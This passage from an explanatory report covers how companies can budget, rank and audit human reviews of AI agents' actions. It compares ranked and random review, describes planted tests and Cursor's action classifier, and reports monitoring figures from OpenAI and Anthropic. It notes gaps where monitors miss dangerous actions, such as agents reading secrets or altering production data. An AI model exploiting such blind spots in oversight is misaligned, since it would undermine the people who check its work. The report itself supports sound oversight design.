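| Ranked reviews often run out early | Scores have risen since last month, or more actions arrive than expected | Recalculate the percentiles and the forecast |
| Reviews often go unused | The forecast is too high, or reviews take longer than nine minutes | Check the forecast, then time the reviews |
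| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The software picks harmless actions, or reviewers approve from habit | Plant tests |
| The catch rate falls during a shift | Fatigue | Change reviewers at midday, or do fewer reviews |
| Incidents come from actions below the cutoff | The score underrates some kind of harm, or the budget is too small | Look for a common type among the incidents |
| Requests wait longer and longer | Reviewers can't keep up | Slow the agents down or add reviewers |

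A reviewer may approve nearly everything because she is missing dangerous actions or because the software is flagging only harmless ones. With the two-stage classifier in the earlier example, about 8 of 48 flagged actions were dangerous, so a perfect reviewer would approve 83 percent. If she approves 98 percent, she is probably missing most of the dangerous ones. But if the software has started flagging only harmless actions, 98 percent could be too low, because she should approve them all. The planted tests help tell these cases apart, since whether she catches a planted action doesn't depend on which real actions the software flags.

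A single incident below the cutoff is also weak evidence that the score is wrong. At α = 1.5, if every action causes some harm, even a perfect ranking leaves about 83 percent of the harm in actions that nobody reviews. Three incidents of the same type, all with low scores, would be much better evidence.

Two other measures can warn the company before an incident happens: the age of the oldest request in the queue and the time a reviewer spends on each request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking both. When the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, it says the system must make agents wait, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. It also recommends keeping some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they stay practiced. In the running example, the ten random reviews could partly serve this purpose.

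### Comparing the plan with simpler rules

A company could save itself much of this trouble by reviewing actions at random or taking them in the order they arrive. In the example with α = 1.5, the expected gains alone give this comparison:

| How the company uses its 50 reviews | Share of the day's total expected gain |
|---|---|
| Random choice from all actions | 0.5% |
| The first 50 actions among the top 1 percent | 10.8% |
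| 30 ranked, 10 random and 10 in reserve, on a day without a fault | 15.6% |
| All 50 ranked | 17.1% |

First come, first served would achieve nearly two-thirds of what full ranking does. With exponential gains, it would achieve about nine-tenths (2.8 percent compared with 3.1 percent). So if the gains have a light tail, a fixed cutoff and a queue may be good enough, although the company would run out of reviews around noon.

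However, this comparison assumes that the scores are right. A ranked rule will always look best if the company judges it by the scores it uses for ranking, so a fair test needs outcomes. The company could take five logged days, pick the 50 actions that each of three rules would have reviewed each day, and have specialists examine all 750 without knowing which rule picked which. This would take one reviewer 15 days. The specialists should count dangerous actions as well as dollars, because one huge loss could decide the comparison in dollars.

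*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) has a design worth copying. It tests several ways of ranking cases for review against random selection, when people can review 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the cases. It measures how much better the final decisions are than with no review. Each ranking uses only information available before the review, and the model that prioritizes a case wasn't trained on that case. Without that separation, such as when a company tunes its scores on March's incidents and then tests them on March's log, the ranking would look better than it is.

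The ranking should also account for whether a reviewer can do anything about a problem. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, the cost of the review and how much an intervention can achieve. When people could review 20 percent of the answers in its benchmark, ranking by risk alone did about as well on one measure as ranking by the value of review. Ranking by value did better on a second measure, across review budgets. This advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix, so a company would have to check whether they hold for its own agent's actions.

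The scores also need testing. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the coding tool Cursor tested a classifier that checks its agents' actions. The team collected about 12 hours of developers' sessions, which yielded 6,122 labeled examples after common duplicates were removed. The worst actions were too rare in these sessions, so the team added synthetic ones, such as an agent reading secrets or changing production data. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the classifier gave mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, its instructions were usually too vague. If a rule ranks actions by scores this unstable, chance decides which actions near the cutoff get reviewed.

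### How much people review in practice

Few published figures show how much reviewing people at AI companies do. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity and went to human teams, which is about seven a day and fewer than one run in 10,000. Many of these conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents sends about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review.

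People at both companies therefore see a much smaller share of the agents' work than one action in 200, and depend far more on software to choose what they see. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every problem employees reported independently. This is reassuring about problems people notice, but it can't reveal those that both the monitor and the employees missed, which a random sample could find, within the limits above.

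Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier in Cursor, a commercial product, blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 percent of users' conversations with the agent include at least one interruption.

### What laws and guidelines require

In the European Union, the main legal requirement is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers only "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. For most systems, the article doesn't specify how many actions people have to review or what share of dangerous ones they have to catch. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd,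 where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (There are exemptions for some police and border uses.)

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit among the high-risk uses. Article 14 probably does not cover a company whose agents edit files and pay invoices, but it would if the company used an agent to screen applicants.

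These requirements don't apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

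A company could have a stop button, a trained reviewer and a written warning about overreliance, and still miss five dangerous actions in six. Green worries that such arrangements let organizations blame the frontline worker when the system fails. He wants public agencies to publish evidence that their oversight works and get public approval before using an algorithm. Catch rates from planted tests would be good evidence for both agencies and companies.

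The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and it has no legal force. Its more practical companion report on agents recommends that humans make decisions at defined points and match the level of intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The responses range from slowing an agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to ending its run. The morning plan follows this advice by separating the compulsory reviews from the rest.

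The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is reasonable for reversible actions, where a company soon sees its mistakes and can repair them. It is much riskier for rare, irreversible harms, because six weeks of random reviews could find no problems even if there were 100 dangerous actions a day.
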